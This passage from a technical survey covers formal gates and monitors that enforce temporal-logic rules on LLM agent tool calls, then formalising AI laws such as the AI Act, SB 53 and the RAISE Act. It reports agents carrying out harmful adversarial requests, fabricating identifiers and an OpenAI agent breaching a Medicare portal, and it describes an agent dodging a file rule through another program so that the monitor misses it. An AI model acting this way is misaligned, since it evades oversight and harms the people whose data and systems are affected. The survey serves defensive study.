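3. *Query a solver.* Z3, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, looks for a complete trace that starts with these steps, comes to an end and satisfies every rule. If one exists, the call goes ahead. If none exists, the call would complete a bad prefix.
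4. *Resample.* If the solver finds no such trace, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

Step 3 requires only that at least one continuation be acceptable. If Agent-C required every continuation to be acceptable, it would reject almost everything, because an agent can nearly always break a rule later.

In one τ-bench task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a camera from order W8855135. The table shows a possible run. Refused calls do not enter the history, so step 0 appears twice.

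| Step | Proposed call | What the solver has to go on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read order W8855135 | Nobody has identified the customer | refused |
| 0 | Identify the customer by email | No rule forbids this | allowed, returns Sofia's user ID |
| 1 | Read order W8855135 | The owner's ID matches the output of step 0 | allowed |
| 2 | Read a different customer's order | The owner's ID matches no earlier output | refused |

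The propositional rule G(a → O v) would have allowed the last call. Agent-C blocks the call because its rule compares the owner of each order with the identified person. When Kamath and colleagues gave the same task to an agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that checks calls against rules written in English, the agent immediately read the order and disclosed its details.

With open-weight models, Agent-C has access to the probability of every possible next token. To obtain a new call, it can therefore return to the start of the call, or to a single argument of the wrong type, and continue from there. Commercial providers don't offer this access, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt to their models. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Resending the prompt lowered success on retail tasks from 42.1% to 36.5% and raised the number of discarded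 tokens from about 18 to 257 per invocation.

If several attempts all fail, Agent-C adds an error message with possible reasons to the prompt. It also refuses a call if the solver finds no answer within two minutes, because only a positive answer allows a call. When the model tries to end the conversation, the solver checks whether the rules permit the run to end there. If an After rule still requires a call, the run ends with an error status. The theorem that every run follows the rules covers only runs that end without this status.

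### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with a language model playing the customer. They also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer wants something the rules forbid. Over all 199 tasks, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The next table covers the ordinary tasks. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the rules.

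| Model and domain | Followed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Task success, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

In the paper's abstract, average task success rises from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. These averages do not follow from the figures for each domain. Averaging those figures, weighted by number of tasks, gives a rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The gain is between 3 and 5 percentage points by either calculation.

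At least part of this gain comes from how success is defined. A run that completes the task but breaks a rule counts as a failure, so a gate that prevents the violation can turn the run into a success without making the agent better at the task. The published tables do not show how many tasks the agents completed regardless of violations.

The effect was larger on the adversarial tasks. Without a gate, Claude carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 retail tasks and 2 of the 17 airline tasks, and GPT-5 did so in about 4% of retail runs and 2% of airline runs. With Agent-C, neither model carried out any of the harmful requests. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, which may break fewer rules without a gate.

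A score of 100% means that no run broke the rules as Kamath and colleagues wrote them. It does not cover rules they left out or the agent's messages to the customer, since the gate checks only tool calls. Some rules require the customer's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent uses to record that the customer agreed. The gate checks this record, not the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote rules from the English policy. With Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, these rules produced the same scores as the handwritten ones, although they included some unnecessary checks.

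Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two other guards, DynaGuard and AgentSpec, but only on Qwen3 models. AgentSpec is a rule language described in *AgentSpec* (2025). Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a payment (trigger) above a set amount (condition), the system asks the user to confirm it (response). In the comparison, DynaGuard and AgentSpec only rejected forbidden calls. Averaged over all three model sizes and all tasks, 37.8% of runs followed the rules without a guard, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The table shows results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on ordinary tasks.

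| Guard | Retail, rules followed | Retail, task success | Airline, rules followed | Airline, task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

AgentSpec scored slightly higher than Agent-C on airline task success. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so rules written by someone more experienced with the language might have scored higher.

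### Rules about files, values and shell commands

Agent-C compares the arguments and outputs of calls. Other gates follow an object through several calls. Many agents use *skills*, packages of instructions, scripts and tools that come with rules in English. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, translate these rules into formulas about the particular files and values in a run. One of their examples comes from a recorded run of image-processing software for a self-driving car. One skill estimated the camera's motion, and another used the estimate to mark moving objects. The rule was

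G((needs_check(x) ∧ use(x)) → O checked(x))

where x is any intermediate result. The agent checked the format of the finished image but never checked the estimate, so it broke the rule even though each call looked normal and the final check succeeded. VIGIL's solver also identifies which events conflict with the rule, so a person can see the reason for a refusal.

On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. On 216 runs with skills from NVIDIA, Databricks and other vendors, it found 34 confirmed violations. One revealed a defect in the rules for NVIDIA's skills, which NVIDIA acknowledged. These figures don't measure whether an agent still finishes its task after a refusal.

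A further problem is that a short terminal command from a coding agent can start a script with many effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks what a command does rather than its text. It first runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds back all network requests. It then infers a list of simple actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", from the program's requests to the operating system. If the rules permit all of these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and sends the network requests; otherwise it discards both.

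Every file has a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", which passes to any copy. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then uploads the report again. The first and third commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and refuses the third because the report is now labelled "sensitive". The label summarises the relevant history, just as a single bit does for the verification rule.

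Sistla and colleagues state that Tether enforces only safety properties. It cannot enforce obligations, and it cannot exactly guarantee non-interference, which concerns several traces. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove seven guarantees about their rules, including that secret data never reaches the agent's context. The proofs hold for runs of any length, provided Tether infers every relevant action correctly.

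In tests on recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether stopped all 344 attacks it was designed to cover, along with 2.3% of the harmless runs in one benchmark and 5.0% in the other. Auto Mode, a language-model monitor in the coding tool Claude Code, used Claude Sonnet 5 and stopped 91.6% of the same attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. When it also received Tether's rules, it stopped 89.2% of the attacks and 3.5% of the harmless runs.

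The restriction to covered attacks matters because rules about the flow of data cannot recognise what the agent was doing in 28.2% of runs in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second. Somebody would have to read the content of those runs, for example to spot a malicious change to a file the agent was allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues also refined their rules by testing them on benchmark runs, so the rules may stop a larger share of harmless runs on new tasks.

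### Rules that require an action

A refund policy may require approval before a refund and a confirmation email afterwards. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write such rules as *contracts*, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, if the authorisation service supplies valid data (assumption), the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit (guarantee). Both parts are formulas of LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces.

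ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, compiles each contract into a finite automaton. At each call it only has to evaluate the propositions and update the automaton's state, which takes far less time than asking a language model for a verdict. It refuses a call if the call would permanently break the contract's guarantee, or if the contract's assumption has permanently failed. Distinguishing these cases lets the operator see whether the agent or the environment was at fault. While a required action can still happen, the contract remains "active". If the session ends without the action, the verdict changes to "fail", which is too late for ContrAgent to prevent the failure but still useful for audits. On four benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues found ContrAgent competitive with language-model judges and other guards.

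Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use obligations to guide the agent while it works. In their example, a company's travel manual has three rules: check the distance before booking, never fly less than 500 kilometres, and book business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seat left. MENTOR also requires the agent to complete the booking it has been asked for. A run for a trip from Toronto to Chicago could go like this:

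1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR refuses and suggests checking the distance.
2. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 kilometres, so flying is allowed.
3. The agent tries to book business class. MENTOR refuses, because nothing shows that the trip is urgent, and suggests economy.
4. The agent tries to finish. MENTOR refuses, because the booking is still missing.
5. The agent books an economy seat and may now finish.

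A language model translates the manual into LTL formulas and constraints on arguments. MENTOR uses the formulas to compute a game between the agent and its environment in advance, as engineers do for shields in reinforcement learning. At each point in the game, it marks which calls would break a requirement or make a later violation unavoidable, and which would bring the agent closer to meeting its obligations. Agent-C's lookahead is less cautious, because its solver accepts a call even when the agent can comply afterwards only if every tool returns a favorable result.

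Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs complied with the manual and completed the task. The table shows the results for two commercial models on the MANTRA benchmark.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, alone → with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, alone → with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
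| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

Each set has 43 to 57 tasks, and the standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points, so chance could explain the smallest gains. On a separate set of banking tasks, MENTOR raised the open model Llama 3.1 from 0% to 76%. Its advice seems to matter a lot, since agents under AgentSpec, DynaGuard and a third guard often kept repeating blocked calls. However, MENTOR acts only on tool calls, and Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks that involve talking to people.

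The gates differ in how they handle a required action that has not happened yet. Refusing to let an agent finish does not ensure that it fulfils its obligations, because it may keep making permitted but useless calls, and MENTOR lets it finish anyway after a preset number of calls.

| Gate | Basis of the verdict | If a required action is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Solver query at each call | The run may end, but with an error status |
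| VIGIL | Solver query at each call | The verdict waits until the run ends |
| ContrAgent | Finite automaton | The verdict waits until the session ends |
| MENTOR | Game computed in advance, solver for arguments | Reminds the agent and refuses to let it finish, up to a limit |
| Tether | Labels and rules on observed effects | Has no rules of this kind |

### What enforcement costs

An agent whose call is blocked may repeat it, try something else or give up. Sometimes an unfinished task is the right outcome. In one τ-bench task, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the refund there, but with Agent-C it declined and passed the case to a human. In other cases, blocking prevents the agent from finishing a task it could have completed properly. With DynaGuard, Qwen3-32B completed 9.6% of ordinary retail tasks within the rules,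 compared with 25.5% without any guard.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in 2,970 τ-bench runs with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Their verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, rather than a formal gate. It could refuse each call up to three times, after which the last proposal went ahead. The table compares an agent that acts directly with one that has a planner and a verifier with access to the rules. "Safe success" means the agent completed the task without any violation.

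| Model and domain | Success, direct → verified | Safe success, direct → verified | Tokens, verified relative to direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The review by Dantas and colleagues says this study showed that blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks completed safely in most settings, because agents found other unsafe routes. Both numbers are in the study, but 94% is its highest interception rate, which GPT-OSS-20B reached on the retail tasks. Safe success was just as low without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rate. Overall success was also not much lower in runs with refusals. Among runs without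 technical errors, 18.7% succeeded when the verifier refused a call, compared with 21.3% when it did not.

The "tax" that the study clearly measures is the use of 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Some of the extra tokens are used by the planner, which a gate does not need. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax as very uncertain because it comes from a single study.

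Safe success was so low mainly because the models made up data. In 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, the agent used an identifier, such as a customer number, that had not come from the session. Sah and colleagues propose an exact check for this, which could have the form

G ∀x (use(x) → O seen(x))

where seen(x) means that a tool has returned the identifier x. This is a safety property, so a formal gate could enforce it. Whether the agent would then find the correct identifier and complete the task is a separate question, and larger models may do better at it than the two in this study.

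Estimates of the benefit are also uncertain. Dantas and colleagues cite a 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions through runtime monitoring, but this figure comes from one study of household agents and cannot be applied to gates in general. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured gates on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found no significant effect. The benefit depends heavily on how often an agent would break the rules without a gate.

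Another drawback is that Tether refuses some harmless actions, which matters more when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack that Tether covers, then at its overall false-alarm rate of 4.7%, it would stop about 10 attacks and 470 harmless runs out of 10,000. One alarm in 48 would be a real attack, far better than one in 420 for keyword rules on recorded tool calls, but Tether would still interrupt many harmless runs. In the tests, 50 of the 74 false alarms were for unrequested edits to protected files. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could prompt the user in such cases instead of refusing.

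Somebody also has to write and check the rules. For *Soteria* (2026), which combines verified planning with a gate, this took a few hours for each of three benchmarks, mostly spent reading the policy and checking generated formulas. Operators can also use the rules to train the agent. A monitor scores each finished run by how well it followed the rules, and the score serves as a reward. The trained agent should propose fewer forbidden calls, but the gate, like a shield, still has to stay in place after training.

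## Laws and company rules as temporal formulas

Engineers wrote most of the rules in the previous sections for one particular system. Legislators and executives write for human readers and leave much to interpretation, so only some of their rules have a clear translation into temporal logic. Four texts on AI provide examples:

- The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the *provider*, who develops such a system or puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it.
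- California's SB 53 covers *frontier developers*. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
- New York's RAISE Act also covers frontier developers.
- Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, the articles on logging, human oversight and deployers apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under Annex I, which covers regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates.

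Article 73, on serious incidents, has applied since 2 August 2026 because the amendment did not postpone its chapter. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start in December 2027, so it probably has little effect before then.

### Six forms of requirement

The table gives one example of each form. F[0, 72] φ means that φ is true at this step or at a later one within 72 hours.

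| Form | Example | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | SB 53: make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | G ¬false_statement |
| Precondition | SB 53: publish a transparency report before or when deploying a new frontier model | G ∀m (deploy(m) → O published(m)) |
| Deadline | RAISE Act: report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | G ∀i (known(i) → F[0, 72] report(i)) |
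| Open-ended duty | SB 53 and RAISE Act: the state office reviews developers' incident reports | G ∀i (report(i) → F review(i)) |
| Comparison between people | AI Act: human oversight must minimise risks to fundamental rights, which include non-discrimination | Needs several traces, since equal treatment is a hyperproperty |
| Judgement of degree | AI Act: oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks" | None, until somebody decides what counts as commensurate |

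A short formula can depend on a difficult labelling function. To evaluate the prohibition in the first row, somebody has to decide whether a statement is materially false and whether it falls under SB 53's exemption for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The duty in the fourth row falls on the regulators and has no deadline, so an office that left a report unread for ten years would not yet have violated the formula.

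Many provisions combine several forms. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep a system's logs "for a period appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months. The minimum period is easy to express:

G ∀x (delete(x) → O[6 months, ∞) created(x))

Under this formula, the deployer deletes a log only if the system created it at least six months earlier. A gate can enforce the rule by blocking earlier deletions. The formula leaves out the word "appropriate", so a deployer who should have kept the logs for two years can satisfy the formula and still break the law.

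A formula can also be stricter than the law. When police use a system to search recorded images for a suspect, Article 26 requires them to request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. A gate that blocked every search without a prior request would forbid searches that the law allows.

### Verification by two people

A remote biometric identification system compares, for example, a face in a crowd with a database. The European Commission's *Article 14* forbids the deployer to act on a match unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. In metric first-order temporal logic, this becomes

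G ∀x (act(x) → ∃p ∃q (p ≠ q ∧ O confirmed(p, x) ∧ O confirmed(q, x)))

If one officer confirms match 17 twice and the deployer then acts on it, the action violates the formula, because p and q must be different people. A rule that only counted confirmations would allow the action. The formula expresses a safety property, and a gate can enforce it if the deployer can act only through software the gate controls.

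The formula leaves out parts of the provision. The two people need "the necessary competence, training and authority", which a deployer could represent with a list of approved staff. "Separately" is harder to represent, since the second officer may agree with the first without looking at the images. The provision also has an exception for police, migration and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.

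For these systems, the Act also requires some of the records that a monitor needs. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system must be able to log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The list does not include the time of each confirmation or what the deployer did afterwards. An auditor with only this minimum log could identify the two officers but not determine whether both confirmed the match before an arrest.

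### A duty to report, with and without a deadline

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, a frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a state office. The time runs from the moment it determines that an incident has occurred, or from the moment it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. In the formula

G ∀i (known(i) → F[0, 72] report(i))

known(i) is true at either moment. Without the time limit, the duty would be

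G ∀i (known(i) → F report(i))

As with the refund rule, no log can show a violation of the second formula, because the developer can still report every incident later.

Under the 72-hour duty, by contrast, a log is a bad prefix if the developer learns of an incident at hour 0 and the log reaches hour 73 without a report.

| Hour | What the log shows | Duty without a deadline | 72-hour duty |
|---|---|---|---|
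| 0 | The developer learns of the incident | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 72 | No report yet | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 73 | No report yet | inconclusive | violated |
| 2,016 | The developer reports | inconclusive | violated |

A monitor can therefore detect a missed deadline, although, as with other deadlines, a gate that only blocks actions cannot prevent one.

Writing the formula also reveals an ambiguity in the word "or". Suppose a developer learns the relevant facts on Monday at 9:00, formally determines on Thursday at 9:00 that an incident has occurred, and reports it on Saturday at 9:00. If each moment starts its own clock, the report is 48 hours late. If meeting either deadline is enough, the report is on time, and a developer could gain time by postponing its determination. The formula above uses the first reading, which seems closer to the purpose of the law.

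SB 53 allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Commission's *Article 73* combines a vague duty with fixed limits. A provider must report a serious incident "immediately" after establishing a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if a person has died and 2 days for a widespread infringement and some other serious incidents. A provider that establishes the link on day 1 and reports on day 14 satisfies the formula for the 15-day limit but has probably not reported "immediately".

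The limit for deaths requires another decision. Suppose a provider learns on day 0 that its system has seriously injured someone, and the person dies on day 12. Read literally, the limit has already passed, because it is ten days from when the provider became aware of the incident. A lawyer would probably start a new count at the death, but the formula has to specify when the count starts.

Article 73 also lets a provider send an incomplete report first, if necessary to be on time, and a complete one later. It sets no date for the complete report, so this part of the duty is again open-ended.

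### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September.

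The American and European laws require reports to their own authorities, so they did not govern a notice to an Australian agency. Their time limits can still be tested on these dates.

| Start of the clock | End of 72 hours | End of 15 days | Time until the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, 18 June | 21 June | 3 July | 84 days |
| Discovery, about 15 August | About 18 August | About 30 August | About 26 days |

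The email came after all four dates. Under a duty without a deadline, it would have been acceptable at any time. OpenAI said it had planned to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full report, and conceded that it should have shared early results before then. A fixed limit that also permits an incomplete first report removes this reason for waiting. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint, a judgement of degree that a fixed limit would replace with a date.

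A clock that starts at discovery does not cover the roughly two months in which nobody noticed the breach. Starting it at the incident would give developers a reason to look harder, but it would also penalise them for incidents they could not reasonably have detected. Outsiders also struggle to check the date of discovery, because it appears only in the developer's own records. A regulator's log begins with the report, so if a developer never reports an incident, a monitor that reads only this log will detect no violation of the 72-hour rule.

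Somebody also has to decide which event counts as the report. Bot Mutiny says that OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, and the agency informed Australia's signals intelligence service, which handles cybersecurity, on 15 September. The agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. If report(i) means only that the developer has sent a message, the formula does not guarantee that anyone who could respond has seen it.

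### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a 37-page draft meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026).

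The first of these requirements corresponds to G(t → X s), "whenever the operator orders a stop, the system has stopped at the next step". Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be *able* to interrupt it, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and that it come to a halt in a safe state. This requirement concerns what could happen, so a log in which nobody pressed the button neither confirms nor refutes it. G(t → X s) also leaves out the safe state, so a car that stops at once in the fast lane satisfies the formula.

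For the second requirement, let w mean that the model works around a rule, d that it completes the task, and f that it gives up and reports failure:

G ¬w ∧ F(d ∨ f)

"Rather than" corresponds to the f in this formula. Suppose the company required F d instead, and a coding agent could finish its task only by reading a forbidden file. No continuation would satisfy both G ¬w and F d, so the agent would have to break one of them. Allowing failure removes the conflict, as long as the agent can always give up. But an agent that gives up on every task also satisfies the original formula, so the company would have to measure separately how often its models fail.

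Defining w is much harder. An agent that works around a rule often does something that the people who wrote the rule did not think of and would have forbidden. If a rule forbids opening a file, for example, the agent might ask another program to print the contents. A monitor for the original rule reports nothing, because the agent has not violated the formula. The company can add each workaround to the definition of w once someone discovers it, but its requirement also covers workarounds that nobody has discovered yet.

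### Data-protection law and traffic law

In *Monitoring the GDPR* (2019), Emma Arfelt, David Basin and Søren Debois expressed parts of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in metric first-order temporal logic and ran a monitor on a real-world log. Several provisions suit this approach because they link one recordable event to another. For example, when a person asks for a copy of their data, an organisation must normally respond within one month. Other provisions, such as the requirement to process data fairly, do not correspond to any single event that a program could record.

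François Hublet, David Basin and Srđan Krstić moved from detecting violations to enforcing rules in *Enforcing the GDPR* (2023). They wrote an enforceable specification of a core set of provisions, mainly on the rights of people whose data an organisation holds, and built three web applications that follow it. They reported that this added only modest development work and running time, and found that these provisions covered the most common causes of fines. Formalising a small part of a law can therefore be worthwhile if organisations break that part most often.

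Traffic law is well suited to formalisation because sensors can measure the position and speed of every vehicle. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Sebastian Maierhofer, Matthias Althoff and colleagues formalised rules for German motorways and checked them on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. The German road traffic regulation was not enough on its own, so they also used the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions.

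One traffic rule written as a temporal formula requires a vehicle to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The formula makes an exception for a short time after another vehicle cuts in, because the driver behind cannot restore the distance instantly. Without this exception, a monitor would report a violation by the driver behind, even though the driver who cut in caused it.

"Safe distance" also needs a definition. The German regulation requires enough space to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, this distance is the speed multiplied by the reaction time. At 130 km/h (about 36 metres per second), it is 36 metres for a reaction time of one second but 11 metres for an automated vehicle that reacts in 0.3 seconds. German driving schools teach a rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half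 the speed in km/h, which gives 65 metres. A vehicle that stays 40 metres behind another satisfies the first two definitions and violates the third, so a violation rate depends heavily on which definition the researchers chose.

### Arguments for and against formal rules

A formula makes a rule explicit. Two auditors who use the same formula on the same labelled log must reach the same verdict, and neither has to trust the company's own assessment. Writing the formula can also expose ambiguities, such as the unclear "or" in New York's reporting duty, before anyone relies on the rule.

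However, third parties can check compliance only if they have the data, and California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year from 2027, and New York from 2028, but these summaries do not contain the individual dates needed to check a deadline. For now, only the state offices and the developers could run such a monitor on the reports.

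One objection is that terms such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" are hard to formalise. Article 14 of the AI Act lists five things that overseers must be enabled to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Three of them are to understand the system's limits, to remain aware that people tend to over-rely on its output, and to interpret that output correctly. All three happen in the overseer's mind, so no log of the system records them.

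Official guidance can make some vague terms precise. Article 26 tells a deployer what to do about a serious incident if it is "not able to reach the provider". According to Freshfields, a law firm that has summarised the European Commission's draft guidance, this includes cases where the provider does not answer within 24 hours, which a monitor can check. However, a fixed time limit may give unreasonable results in unusual cases, and legislators often use vague terms to avoid such results.

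Another option is to leave the judgement to a person and formalise only the procedure. A company could require a named official to decide whether a system's oversight is appropriate, and a monitor could check G(use → O approved). This ensures that somebody made the decision, but not that it was right.

People can also comply with a formal rule without serving the purpose of the law. A developer can meet a 72-hour limit with a nearly empty report, and two officers can confirm every match with a click, without checking it. If managers judge their staff by the monitor's verdicts, the staff have a reason to do this. The same problem arises when officials apply written rules mechanically, but a monitor applies a rule to every case and cannot detect when the result is absurd. This is a good reason to treat its verdict as evidence for a human reviewer and to keep the original text of the law as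 the authority.

The most serious objection is that developers choose what gets encoded. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but they write the framework themselves, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. A developer with a weak framework could therefore do almost anything and still pass a monitor that checked compliance perfectly. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version, so outsiders may be checking its conduct against outdated rules in the meantime.

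Developers can sometimes set even the time limits. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, according to the law as quoted in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York has a similar rule, but the state office has to agree to the schedule. This difference matters more than the choice of logic, because in California the developer can largely determine when the monitor would report a violation.

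These objections apply much less to deadlines and preconditions that legislators have already written precisely. Writing the 72-hour limit as a formula requires few additional choices, and checking the formula can reveal a missed report that a busy office might overlook.

### Whether regulators require temporal specifications

None of the provisions discussed here requires or recommends temporal logic or any other formal notation. Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs but no particular format, so a monitor that can read one compliant provider's logs may be unable to read another's. The European Commission must issue guidelines on the articles about logging, oversight and deployers, and these guidelines could define the necessary events more precisely.

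Some technical standards outside AI law do recommend such methods. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists temporal logic among its formal methods. Its 2010 edition highly recommends formal methods for specifying software at the highest of its four safety levels. The standards body IEEE publishes a temporal language for hardware, the Property Specification Language, which is optional for chip designers.
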